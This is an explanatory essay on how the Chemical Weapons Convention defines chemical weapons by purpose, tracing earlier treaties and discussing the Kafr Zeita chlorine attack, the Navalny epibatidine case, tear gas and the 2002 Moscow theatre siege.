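# The general-purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether AI could be governed the same way

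## Why chemical weapons could not be banned by banning chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, and almost every country now belongs to it. Under its central rule, the general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor (a chemical that takes part in making one) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Because the ban depends on intended use, a factory may still make tonnes of a chemical that was used to kill soldiers in 1915.

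Governments that want to control artificial intelligence face a similar problem. An AI model can do many things, most of them harmless, and companies build it mainly for civilian customers. Whether a ban based on purpose could work for AI depends a good deal on why diplomats chose one for chemicals, which they did only after trying most of the simpler options.

### Chemicals with two uses

Chlorine is the plainest case. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but the gas also destroys the lining of the lungs and suffocates its victims. On 22 April 1915 German forces released around 160 tonnes of it against Allied lines near the Belgian town of Ypres. The EU Institute for Security Studies' *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* begins the history of modern chemical warfare with this attack. Armies soon found phosgene more effective, and it is now a bulk raw material for polycarbonate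 and polyurethane plastics. Precursors also have both military and civilian uses. Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* points out that thiodiglycol, from which chemists can make mustard gas, is also a solvent in printing inks.

Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, some 100,000 of them fatal, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide that the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) produced while the treaty was being negotiated. The wish to ban gas was strong, but chlorine, which was used as a weapon at Ypres, is also used to treat drinking water. A treaty that banned weapons by banning chemicals would have had to either prohibit chlorine for water treatment or leave it legal as a weapon. Arms controllers call goods with both civilian and hostile uses dual-use.

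### What the early bans left open

In the first modern attempt at a ban, the Hague Declaration of 1899, governments renounced "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". At Ypres, during the First World War, the Germans released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it. They fired no projectiles, so, Kenyon notes, they did not technically breach the Declaration. All sides then moved on to gas shells and mortars and seem to have dropped their legal scruples, so better drafting might not have helped. Still, a ban tied to one device can be evaded by inventing another.

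After the war, governments considered restricting the chemicals themselves. At the Washington naval conference, a subcommittee of experts reported in January 1922 that the peacetime use of several war gases had grown too large to restrict the manufacture of any particular one. Some delegates thought the law might limit quantities, but most considered even that impractical. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, which reprints these conclusions, recounts how the American delegation then overruled its own experts and obtained a complete ban on using gas in war. France refused to ratify the treaty because of its submarine clauses, and the treaty never came into force.

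The next attempt was to restrict trade. In May 1925 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, held a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The American delegate Theodore Burton proposed to forbid the export of gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war", which was already a test of purpose. A French delegate immediately asked which chemicals had only military uses and which also had peaceful ones, and the conference's military committee put the question to scientists. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) quotes their answers at length. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France told the committee that most of the substances were common materials, made in large quantities for peacetime needs. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University added that chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight", which gave an advantage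 to any country with a large chemical industry and hostile intentions.

The committee gave up on the trade ban. It judged such a ban unworkable in most cases and useless against a state that made its own chemicals. Its rapporteur, the Italian general De Marinis, added that a ban would leave states without a chemical industry at a dangerous disadvantage. There was also a legal obstacle, which matters most for the history of the purpose rule. In 1925 no general rule of international law clearly prohibited gas warfare, so a government could buy gas to use in battle and its purpose would be lawful. Burton's draft therefore had no forbidden purpose to refer to, which a ban by purpose requires.

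The delegates therefore banned the use of chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and any similar liquid, material or device. It also forbids bacteriological warfare. This wording is far broader than that of 1899 and does not depend on a list or a particular device. But it left two large gaps: states could still develop, make and store gas, and they were bound only "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads this phrase as creating a contract among the parties, which lapsed towards a state that broke it and did not protect colonies, insurgents or countries that had not joined. About 40 states made this explicit in formal reservations that kept their right to retaliate in kind.

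In practice the Protocol was a promise not to use chemical weapons first. Italy used gas in Ethiopia from 1935 and Japan in China from 1937, and the share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme peaked on the eve of the Second World War. In Kenyon's judgement, the armies held back in that war mainly because they feared retaliation. The Protocol is still in force, with 146 parties in April 2025. Most of them have since withdrawn their reservations, and most lawyers now think its ban on use binds every state.

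### Defining the weapon by its purpose

Once the use of gas was unlawful, diplomats could build on that prohibition to ban preparations for using it. The League's disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, and in May it referred the question to a special committee of fourteen states, whose seven meetings are recorded in League of Nations (1932). The committee's unanimous report proposed outlawing the use of any noxious substance, natural or synthetic, to injure an adversary. By December the members were asking what a ban on preparation should cover, and the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) already treated offensive, defensive and police material separately. The Trench (2015) finds the foundations of the general-purpose criterion in the May report. The complete rule first appeared in the draft treaty before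 the conference, which broke up in 1934 with nothing signed.

The earliest treaty in force to define a chemical weapon in this way appears to be a regional one from 1954. West Germany was joining the Western European Union, a defence pact built on the 1948 Brussels Treaty, and promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Its partners had to define exactly what a country with a huge chemical industry had given up. An annex to Protocol No. III, printed in the Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), defined a chemical weapon as any equipment "expressly designed to use, for military purposes", the toxic properties of any chemical substance. The definition also covered chemicals capable of use in such equipment, except in quantities that did "not exceed peaceful civilian requirements".

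The definition includes both purpose and quantity, and the annex, which came into force on 6 May 1955, names no chemical. It resembles the later Convention only in part. The 1954 definition began with equipment and covered chemicals by reference to it, and it included some odd properties besides toxicity, such as "anti-lubricating" ones. The commitment was also made by only one state and overseen by its allies. The pact's arms control agency could inspect plants, but its inspectors had to look for finished weapons and components and stay out of manufacturing processes and goods meant for civilian use.

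The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applied the idea in a worldwide treaty. Vaccine makers and hospitals need dangerous microbes, so a list of banned germs would have had the same problem as a list of banned gases. The parties instead gave up biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They left the ban on use to the Geneva Protocol. They also provided for no inspections, because governments believed that a biological ban could do without elaborate checks. The Soviet Union, a founding party, ran a large secret weapons programme despite the ban. The parties put off a ban on chemical weapons, but promised to go on negotiating in good faith.

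Those negotiations took another twenty years, in the standing disarmament body in Geneva. They ended with a purpose rule partly because a draft containing one was already available. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies had submitted a draft chemical treaty that Kenyon describes as an adaptation of the biological text. But the negotiators also examined the alternatives. Belgium went through them one by one in a working paper of April 1980, the Committee on Disarmament's *Proposed definition of a chemical warfare agent and chemical munitions* (1980).

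According to the Belgian paper, a threshold of lethality fails because a substance can disable people at doses that do not kill, as a slight exposure to nerve gas does. A description by chemical structure works only for some families, including the nerve agents. Tests of military suitability, such as shelf life, fail because an army can do without a long shelf life if it mixes the agent on the spot. Binary weapons, for example, keep two less toxic components in separate containers until they combine in the warhead on the way to the target. Belgium wanted a list of names only if it stayed open-ended.

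The history of nerve agents is a stronger argument against a closed list than any in the paper. German chemists discovered tabun and sarin in the late 1930s while researching insecticides. If delegates in Geneva had drawn up a careful list of war gases in 1925, it would have left out both, because nobody had made them yet. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the final definition is intended to cover known, unknown and future toxic chemicals.

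Belgium wanted all the tests applied together because it did not think purpose was enough either. It discussed phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry uses in bulk, so a large stock alone does not prove a breach. A state would be in breach only if it held more than its lawful uses required and could offer no satisfactory economic explanation. Yet a manufacturer may accumulate a surplus for innocent reasons, and Belgium expected that discovering one would bring "interminable" argument and distrust unless the state had declared the stock beforehand and let an international body monitor it. Quantities are also easier to inspect than intentions. The negotiators eventually used a general definition to settle what is forbidden, and lists of chemicals, called schedules, to settle which activities states must report and open to inspectors.

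### The Convention and its organisation

Negotiators finished the Convention's text in September 1992. Representatives of 130 states signed it at a meeting in Paris that opened on 13 January 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997 with 87 members. Each State Party (a country bound by the Convention) undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer chemical weapons, to use them, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do any of this. It must destroy its own chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and any chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory. It must also make the same acts crimes for people under its jurisdiction.

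The words "never under any circumstances" close the gaps left by the 1925 Geneva Protocol. A State Party may not answer a chemical attack with chemical weapons, even if the attacker is outside the treaty, and the ban applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. The Convention allows no reservations. Giving up retaliation was a concession by some governments. France had argued for keeping a "security stock" for retaliation until every possessor had joined, and the United States had backed the idea until May 1991.

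The Convention now has 193 States Parties. Of the four countries outside it, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Convention through three organs. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes all members, meets every year to review how the treaty is working and take the main decisions. Between its sessions, an Executive Council of 41 member states handles day-to-day business, including questions about whether a country is complying. The Technical Secretariat, a permanent staff led by a Director-General, receives members' declarations and sends out inspectors. Each member also has a National Authority, a government office that collects data from the country's industry and deals with the OPCW.

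Much of the OPCW's early work was overseeing the destruction of existing weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles. Russia and the United States had by far the largest, with about 40,000 and 29,000 tonnes of agent respectively towards the end of the treaty talks. The Convention gave states ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to fifteen. In UNIDIR's *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), Alexander Kelle already doubted that they would meet the deadline. The United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023, eleven years after the latest date the treaty allowed. OPCW inspectors were permanently present at the destruction plants, and the organisation verified that every declared stockpile had been destroyed.

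This is a remarkable result, but the purpose of the chemicals was hardly in doubt in this part of the work. A rocket full of sarin is obviously a weapon. It is harder to judge the purpose of a drum of phosgene at a plastics works, because phosgene is used to make plastics but can also be used as a weapon.

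## How the Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose

A drum of phosgene may change legal status when its owner's plans change. Article II of the Convention (full text in the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*) treats each of three things as a chemical weapon, even on its own: toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices that release them, and equipment for using such munitions. The rule about chemicals is usually called the "general-purpose criterion", although the phrase doesn't appear in the treaty. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, called the criterion central to the health of the Convention.

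### Toxic chemicals and precursors

The Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently through its "chemical action on life processes". The harm has to be chemical, so a bomb that kills by blast or fire is not a chemical weapon. The definition does not cover harm to plants, so a weedkiller counts as a toxic chemical only if it can also harm people or animals in these ways. The treaty's preamble only recalls a ban on herbicides in warfare that exists elsewhere in international law.

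Article II sets no minimum dose in defining a toxic chemical. The chemical need only be one that "can" cause harm, so many ordinary medicines qualify because an overdose is dangerous. Temporary incapacitation is enough, so anaesthetics and tear gas also qualify. Origin makes no difference, so a poison from a frog or a bean counts just as one made in a chemical reactor does.

The definition of a precursor is just as wide. It covers a chemical however early it enters the production process, so it includes some very basic raw materials as well as thiodiglycol, the ink solvent.

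The schedules do not limit either definition, but the US government analysis predicted that most governments would still use them to decide what counts as a chemical weapon. By 2002 Pearson was already correcting people who thought the treaty did not cover the Novichok nerve agents because no schedule named them.

### A ban with an exception

Without its exception, the definition would cover chemicals held by many of the world's pharmacies and most of its chemical plants. Toxic chemicals and precursors are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

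The Convention prohibits toxic chemicals by default, whereas a law built on a list would allow anything not listed. If a chemist makes a new poison tomorrow, the ban covers it from the first gram unless the chemist has a permitted reason for making it. The exception holds for as long as the facts support it, and nobody has to apply for it. A waterworks, for example, needs no certificate from The Hague showing that its chlorine is not a weapon.

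The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for only four purposes. The first is peaceful use, including industry, agriculture, research and medicine, which accounts for nearly all the chemicals in the world. The second is protection, which allows a state to hold some poison to test gas masks or train soldiers to work in contaminated areas. The third is military use that does not depend on poisoning anyone, and the US government gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples. The fourth is law enforcement, including domestic riot control, though states still disagree about how much this allows.

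Under the types-and-quantities test, the type and amount of a chemical must be consistent with whichever of these purposes its holder claims. The US government gives the example of using nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners. Catching them is law enforcement, but nerve gas is never a suitable chemical for it, so a police force that stocked nerve gas for this purpose would be holding a chemical weapon. Similarly, a laboratory that tests mask filters can justify a few grams of sarin but not a hundred tonnes. Article II gives no figures, so what counts as "consistent" has to be judged for each chemical and each purpose.

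Anyone who wants to classify a particular stock can therefore work through four questions:

1. Can the chemical kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action, or does it take part in making one that can? If not, it is not a chemical weapon.
2. Does the holder intend it for one of the four permitted purposes? If not, it is a chemical weapon.
3. Is it a type of chemical, in a form, that suits that purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon.
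4. Is the quantity consistent with that purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon. If so, the holder may keep it.

A toxic chemical is lawful only if it passes all of the last three questions. An accuser who can show that a stock is far too large therefore does not also have to prove what the holder intended. But even a reasonable quantity of chlorine is a weapon if the holder means to gas somebody with it.

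Article II also does not specify whose intention counts. The same drum of chemicals may be lawful while the manufacturer has it and become a weapon once it reaches a buyer who intends a prohibited use. The Convention binds only states, so whether a manufacturer who knows of that intention commits a crime depends on national law. Pearson thought it vital that governments write the general-purpose criterion into their own laws, because a country that did not could become a safe haven for people who supply chemicals to terrorists.

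### Munitions and equipment

A munition or device is a chemical weapon if its makers "specifically designed" it to cause death or other harm through the toxic properties of the chemicals it releases, even if it contains none. The US government reads the clause as covering empty spray tanks and canisters designed to spread poison, and a state must declare and destroy these just as it would a full shell. The treaty covers chemicals and munitions "together or separately" because otherwise a government could keep its shells in one depot and its nerve agent in another, and argue that neither was a weapon. Syria is still destroying munitions. According to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026), the OPCW confirmed in September 2026 that the authorities there had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs.

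The clause on equipment is narrower still, covering only equipment specifically designed for use "directly in connection with" chemical munitions. The US government takes "directly" to mean "solely". Guns and aircraft that could deliver gas but also have other uses therefore stay legal, as do munitions designed to make smoke. Without this limit, the treaty would have banned a large share of every army's equipment.

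The difference between the two tests makes sense because the design of a shell with a burster and a cavity for liquid agent shows what it is for, while nothing about chlorine does. But the design test does not cover an ordinary crop sprayer, even in the hands of someone who plans to spray nerve agent with it. In that case, only the rule about chemicals applies.

### The same chlorine in three places

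Suppose a waterworks treats 100 million litres of water a day and adds two milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It would use 200 kilograms a day, or about 73 tonnes a year. Chlorine is a toxic chemical, so the waterworks needs the exception. Treating water is a peaceful purpose, chlorine is a standard chemical for it, and a reserve of six tonnes would last a month. The stock is therefore lawful, although it is large enough to kill many people. If the same waterworks held 500 tonnes, nearly seven years' supply, somebody should ask why it needs so much.

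Storing the same chlorine at a military depot proves little, since soldiers need clean water too. If the army can name the treatment plants that the chlorine supplies, and the amount matches their needs, the stock is still lawful. If it can name no use, the exception for permitted purposes does not apply, and the chlorine counts as a chemical weapon by default. Article II does not say who has to prove what, so an outsider who finds such a store has grounds to demand an explanation but may still lack enough evidence to prove a violation.

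The OPCW faced a similar problem in January 2026, when its staff visited a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. Chemical weapons experts who had worked for the former Syrian government had told the OPCW about them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says the cylinders "could be declared as chemical weapons" and does not name their contents. The cylinders were gone when the team arrived, and without examining them it was hard to say anything more definite. Syrian officials said that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a local scrapyard, where the inspectors saw parts that may have come from them. The new authorities opened an investigation.

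In the third place, the purpose is much easier to establish. On the evening of 1 October 2016, during the Syrian civil war, a yellow gas cylinder hit a cave system at Kafr Zeita, about 300 metres from a hospital. An OPCW fact-finding mission found that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon (OPCW, 2022). A second OPCW team, which looked for the perpetrators, reported on 21 January 2026 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped the cylinder, which burst and released chlorine gas (OPCW, 2026). The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more, but the team recorded no deaths. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that chlorine was the only chemical involved.

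The chemical evidence for this is strong. Photographs from the next morning show a red-brown surface where the cylinder's brass valve had snapped. Brass turns this colour when it loses its zinc. In laboratory tests, chlorine gas produced the same colour within half an hour, while bleach turned the brass black-green and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly in a day. Paint at the base of the cylinder's neck also contained 21 times as much of a chlorine by-product as paint further down, which fits a release from the top. Corrosion soon hides the red-brown colour, so the team could also rule out that somebody had planted an old cylinder from an earlier attack.

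If the cylinder had simply leaked at a waterworks, it would not have been a chemical weapon. It was an industrial product, made in 2001 to hold up to 160 kilograms of chlorine. In a correction of 31 March 2026, the Secretariat added that such cylinders have multiple uses and that it had listed the stamped markings only as a description, not to indicate the cylinder's origin or contents (OPCW, 2026). The evidence of purpose was what someone had done to the cylinder. The cap that normally protects the valve was missing, so gas could escape more easily. Footage from the site shows a steel strap and a fin from a cradle around the cylinder, and a dent in its head indicates that a solid disc had covered the nose. These additions would make the cylinder fall head first and break open.

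Of the four questions, the chlorine fails the one about purpose, because dropping it on people is not a permitted use. The cylinder with its cradle, fins and nose disc also appears to meet the design test for a munition, and would have met it before the helicopter took off. The helicopter does not meet that test, because it has other uses. The team did not draw these legal conclusions. Its job was to establish facts. It has no authority to make a final finding that a state broke the Convention, and leaves that to the OPCW's member states.

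### A poison on no list

Chlorine is well known as a war gas, but few people outside pharmacology had heard of epibatidine before February 2026. None of the Convention's schedules names it. Alexei Navalny, Russia's most prominent opposition leader, had died suddenly in an Arctic penal colony two years earlier, and Russia attributed his death to natural causes. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) describes epibatidine as a toxin from South American frogs that does not occur naturally in Russia, and concludes that poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death.

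Russia disputes both the facts and the law. In a note to the OPCW, it dismissed the charge as "absurd insinuations" and, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, argued that the OPCW could not consider the matter because epibatidine falls outside the Convention. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) quotes Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, as saying that Russia was ready for an expert discussion "based on facts". In March, TASS reported, Tarabrin told the Executive Council that the samples had spent a long time in a Western country, where somebody could have added synthetic epibatidine to them.

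The then Director-General told the five governments in a letter on 2 March, and the Council on 10 March, that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxic properties is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin and however it was made. It therefore does not matter whether the epibatidine came from a frog or a laboratory. The Director-General added that ricin and saxitoxin, both natural poisons, are on Schedule 1, so the Convention has always covered toxins of biological origin. The Biological Weapons Convention may also apply.

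Under the wording of Article II, a poison can escape the definition only if it cannot harm people or animals, or if its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. A poison is not exempt because it is missing from the schedules or because it occurs naturally, as frog toxins do.

The legal answer does not establish that anyone poisoned Navalny. The Director-General called the toxin "reportedly identified" and gave no opinion on the laboratory results. If Tarabrin's suggestion about the samples were true, there would have been no weapon in the prison. The definition of a chemical weapon cannot settle whether it is true. The five governments formally requested clarification under the Convention, and Russia replied on 13 March, as the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records.

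Laboratories have been able to make epibatidine since the 1990s, when researchers hoped to develop painkillers from it. They gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. Epibatidine is more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. A pharmacologist who keeps a little of it to study pain has a research purpose and a quantity that fits it, so the vial is lawful. If a poisoner took the same vial, it would be a chemical weapon, and weighing it would not reveal this because the quantity would be the same.

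The accusing governments therefore argued from the circumstances. Navalny was in the custody of the Russian state, which in their view alone had the means and the motive. The Czech Republic (2026) used reasoning close to the treaty's own when it told the Executive Council that epibatidine is not known to occur naturally in Russia and that no "plausible benign explanation" exists for its presence. If the laboratories are right, this is a strong argument, because there are few innocent reasons for epibatidine to be in a prisoner's body.

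### How investigators infer intent

Governments and inspectors cannot observe an intention, so they infer it from what they can observe. Amounts and packaging are often the most useful evidence. Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith worked through an example in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), when the US Senate was considering whether to ratify the treaty. They imagined a stockpile of howitzer shells loaded with a riot control agent, an irritant such as tear gas, and checked the stockpile against each permitted purpose.

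A stockpile of howitzer shells is a stockpile of chemical weapons even if the shells contain a chemical that police forces hold lawfully. The shells have no industrial, medical or other peaceful use, and howitzers have no legitimate place in policing. An army might conceivably want a few shells to train its own troops to operate among toxic chemicals, but it would not need a stockpile. The authors could see no other military use that would not amount to chemical warfare. A state that owns the shells must therefore declare and destroy them, even though nobody has fired one. The authors based this conclusion only on the form and number of the shells, and treated the shell as part of the "type" that the Convention requires to match the purpose.

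How the chemical is to be delivered can be just as revealing. The fins at Kafr Zeita were evidence of an attack because they stabilise a cylinder in flight, which a cylinder meant for a swimming pool does not need. The weather there also suited an attack, with a wind of about one metre per second that would have kept the gas near the ground where it landed. But calm evenings are common, so although the wind shows that a gas attack was practical, it is weak evidence that anybody planned one, much weaker than the fins.

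Secrecy is harder to interpret. Failing to declare something that the treaty requires a state to declare is suspicious, but companies keep trade secrets and armies keep most things secret. For example, the new Syrian authorities gave the Kafr Zeita team flight records for Hama, the base it suspected, and the records show no helicopter of the right type leaving at the right time. Experts told the team that leaving a chemical mission out of the log would fit the air force's secretive habits. That may well be so, but a missing entry is equally compatible with innocence, so it should not count for much either way. The case for Hama depends more on witnesses, including at least five aircraft spotters, and on ruling out other bases.

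One objection is that evidence such as fins and victims appears late, while a ban on possessing weapons ought to work before anyone uses them. A government could buy chlorine for its waterworks in good faith, or claim to, and give it to the air force in the week a war began. Until then, every cylinder would appear to be for water treatment. On this view, the general-purpose criterion bans an intention, which no inspector can see.

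However, the Convention's definition does not depend only on intent. Under the types-and-quantities test, a state that holds a chemical must have a use for that much of it, and others can check the claim against the number of waterworks, the output of a factory or the needs of a training school. As the howitzer example shows, this part of the criterion can be observed long before an attack. Under Article II, a plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility if it was built to make a chemical that can serve as a weapon and has no lawful use in that country above one tonne a year, but plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. Inspectors can measure capacity without knowing the owner's motives.

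This reply works best for substances with few lawful uses, such as the classic nerve agents, where even a modest stock needs a very good explanation. It is much weaker for chlorine. The hypothetical waterworks above uses more chlorine in a day than the cylinder at Kafr Zeita could hold, so the loss of one such cylinder might not stand out in its accounts. The reply is also weak for epibatidine, because a lethal dose is so small that a legitimate research sample could contain one. Two of the cases in which governments and investigators have relied on the criterion in 2026 involve these chemicals, for which the quantity test gives little warning.

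The Convention's ban on military preparations partly addresses the problem of chlorine. The US government interprets the ban as covering planning, organisation and training. An army that intends to fight with chlorine has to adapt containers, train crews and work out how to deliver the gas, and these activities may leave traces even while the chlorine is in ordinary cylinders. But the traces can be slight. At Kafr Zeita, the only visible alterations were a cradle with fins, a nose disc and a missing valve cap, and the OPCW did not attribute the attack until more than nine years later.

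## Riot control, law enforcement and incapacitating drugs as disputed purposes

The hard part with chlorine is usually finding out what the holder intends, whereas with tear gas everybody may know the intent and still disagree about whether the Convention permits it. One of the four permitted purposes is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", but the treaty does not define law enforcement. Lawyers and officials in Washington were already arguing about the rules for tear gas in 1994, three years before the Convention came into force.

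### The rules on tear gas

The Convention has a special category for tear gas and similar irritants. Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is not listed in any of the schedules and quickly causes irritation or disabling physical effects that disappear "within a short time" after exposure ends. In 2014 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, considered 59 chemicals and found that only 17 met this definition, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). One of the 17 was CS, a common tear gas.

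Under Article I, States Parties may not use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Police may use them, because law enforcement is a permitted purpose. A CS grenade is therefore lawful in a riot but unlawful in a battle, and many situations fall between the two. The treaty does not specify whose law a state may enforce, or where. A government fighting rebels at home could claim to be only enforcing its criminal law.

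In the statement printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith proposed guidelines to fill these gaps. A state could enforce its law only where international law already lets it do so, which mostly means on its own territory or with the consent of the state concerned. Peacekeepers would need specific permission from the United Nations to use tear gas, and a general mandate to use "all necessary means" would not be enough. The guidelines would also rule out the case of the government and the rebels, because nothing that amounts to a method of warfare could count as law enforcement.

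### Whether tear gas can be a chemical weapon

A more basic disagreement was whether the general-purpose criterion applies to riot control agents. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued from the treaty's definitions that it does. A chemical that irritates or disables people for a short time temporarily incapacitates them, which makes it a toxic chemical under the treaty, so the criterion covers every riot control agent. The list of permitted purposes also includes domestic riot control, which would hardly be necessary if the criterion did not cover tear gas.

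The US government took the opposite view. Its ambassador Stephen Ledogar told the Senate in April 1994 that the treaty defines riot control agents separately to show that "they themselves are not considered chemical weapons". On this reading, the treaty only bans using them as a method of warfare. The treaty's structure gave this view reasonable support, because the separate ban in Article I would be redundant if the criterion already covered tear gas and so prohibited its use in war.

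Chayes and his colleagues replied that the negotiators had probably repeated the rule on purpose. The United States had long maintained that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not cover tear gas, and an explicit ban would keep anyone from arguing the same about the new treaty. They cited no negotiating record for this, so it remains a plausible guess. Their argument from the definitions is much stronger, because Ledogar's reading would require exempting a whole class of chemicals from the treaty's central rule, and the definition of a toxic chemical contains no such exemption.

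The two readings have different consequences even before any fighting starts. On Ledogar's reading, an army could develop and test CS artillery shells and store thousands of them, and would break the treaty only by firing one. The Geneva Protocol similarly banned use but let states prepare for it. If Chayes and his colleagues were right, the shells would be illegal from the start, like the howitzer shells in their example. They also worried that armies that trained with tear gas shells would get used to the idea of chemical warfare and gradually return to more dangerous chemicals.

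### Saving lives with tear gas

Both sides agreed that the Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare, but they disagreed about what counts as one. In the 1970s President Gerald Ford had renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, except in "defensive military modes to save lives". His Executive Order 11850 gives examples of such uses, and Chayes, Meselson and Smith tested four of them against their guidelines.

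They concluded that guards may use tear gas on rioting prisoners of war, because prisoners are no longer combatants and keeping order in a camp has little to do with winning the war. A convoy behind the lines may use it against a violent crowd, but not against enemy fighters. A team rescuing a downed aircrew may sometimes use it on civilians who get in the way, but never on enemy soldiers.

The hardest case Chayes and his colleagues consider is an attack in which soldiers advance behind civilians. The American order allows tear gas here, in the hope of shooting fewer civilians. They would prohibit it because driving the civilians away also removes the soldiers' cover, which is a military advantage whatever the motive. They also doubt that the gas would help the civilians, because people who are choking and half blind will have trouble getting out of the line of fire.

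Under their rule for combatants, no army may use a toxic chemical against enemy fighters for its toxic effects, even to spare the fighters' lives. They accepted that this might occasionally forbid a humane act, but preferred a fixed rule because governments would otherwise make self-serving claims about their intentions. Although the treaty defines weapons by purpose, they proposed to settle this question by whom the chemical is used against, which outsiders can check more easily.

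When the US Senate approved the Convention in April 1997, it required the President to leave Executive Order 11850 in place and to certify that American forces could still use riot control agents against combatants in some peacekeeping operations.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. After three days, Russian special forces pumped an aerosol of an incapacitating drug into the building, then stormed it and ended the siege. The drug killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The US State Department, as quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, puts the number of dead hostages at 129.

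Russia's health minister said afterwards that the gas was based on derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. British government chemists later found two such drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors. The tear gas CS irritates the eyes and airways, so people want to get away from it. An opioid instead acts on the central nervous system, makes people unconscious and, at a slightly higher dose, stops their breathing. An unconscious person cannot walk out into fresh air, and the drug's effect does not reliably wear off when the exposure ends.

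The drug was therefore not a riot control agent, but its use could still have been legal. Russia could point to the phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control", where "including" implies that law enforcement is wider than riot control. The Convention's detailed rules also exclude law enforcement as a purpose only for chemicals on Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled, and no schedule lists fentanyl or its derivatives. On this reading, police may use any toxic chemical outside Schedule 1 if its type and quantity suit the task, and freeing hostages is a law enforcement task.

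Chayes, Meselson and Smith had warned about this loophole eight years earlier. They wrote that several states were already developing new disabling chemicals and would probably claim they were for law enforcement. Their guidelines would have allowed police to use only chemicals that meet the definition of a riot control agent, which excludes opioids. They based this limit on the purposes of the Convention and on human rights law. They also had to add an exception for executions, because a lethal injection is a toxic chemical too. The limit is sensible, but Article II contains neither it nor the exception, so the guidelines were more a proposal than an interpretation of the text.

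One could also question whether the siege was a police matter. The militants belonged to one side of a war inside Russia. If that made them combatants, using the drug against them was a method of warfare under the proposed guidelines, although the theatre was far from the fighting and most of the people inside were civilians. The European Court of Human Rights considered the siege in 2011, but under the right to life. It accepted the decision to use the drug but found against Russia for poorly planning the rescue and medical care.

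### The decision of 2021

The OPCW's members did not act on the loophole until 1 December 2021, nineteen years after the siege, when they adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) at their annual conference. In this decision, they declared the aerosolised use of such chemicals "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". If police intend to spray such a drug into a room, it therefore no longer has a permitted purpose and is a chemical weapon under the general-purpose criterion.

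The decision relies on the Scientific Advisory Board's finding that these drugs can have a very low safety margin when used as an aerosol. The board gave three reasons, all illustrated by the theatre. A gas spreads unevenly, so a hostage near a vent may inhale far more than one at the back. People also vary in how strongly they react. Finally, the drug has to work before a gunman can shoot or detonate a bomb, which requires a higher dose. A hospital can give the same drug safely because an anaesthetist measures each patient's dose and watches their breathing.

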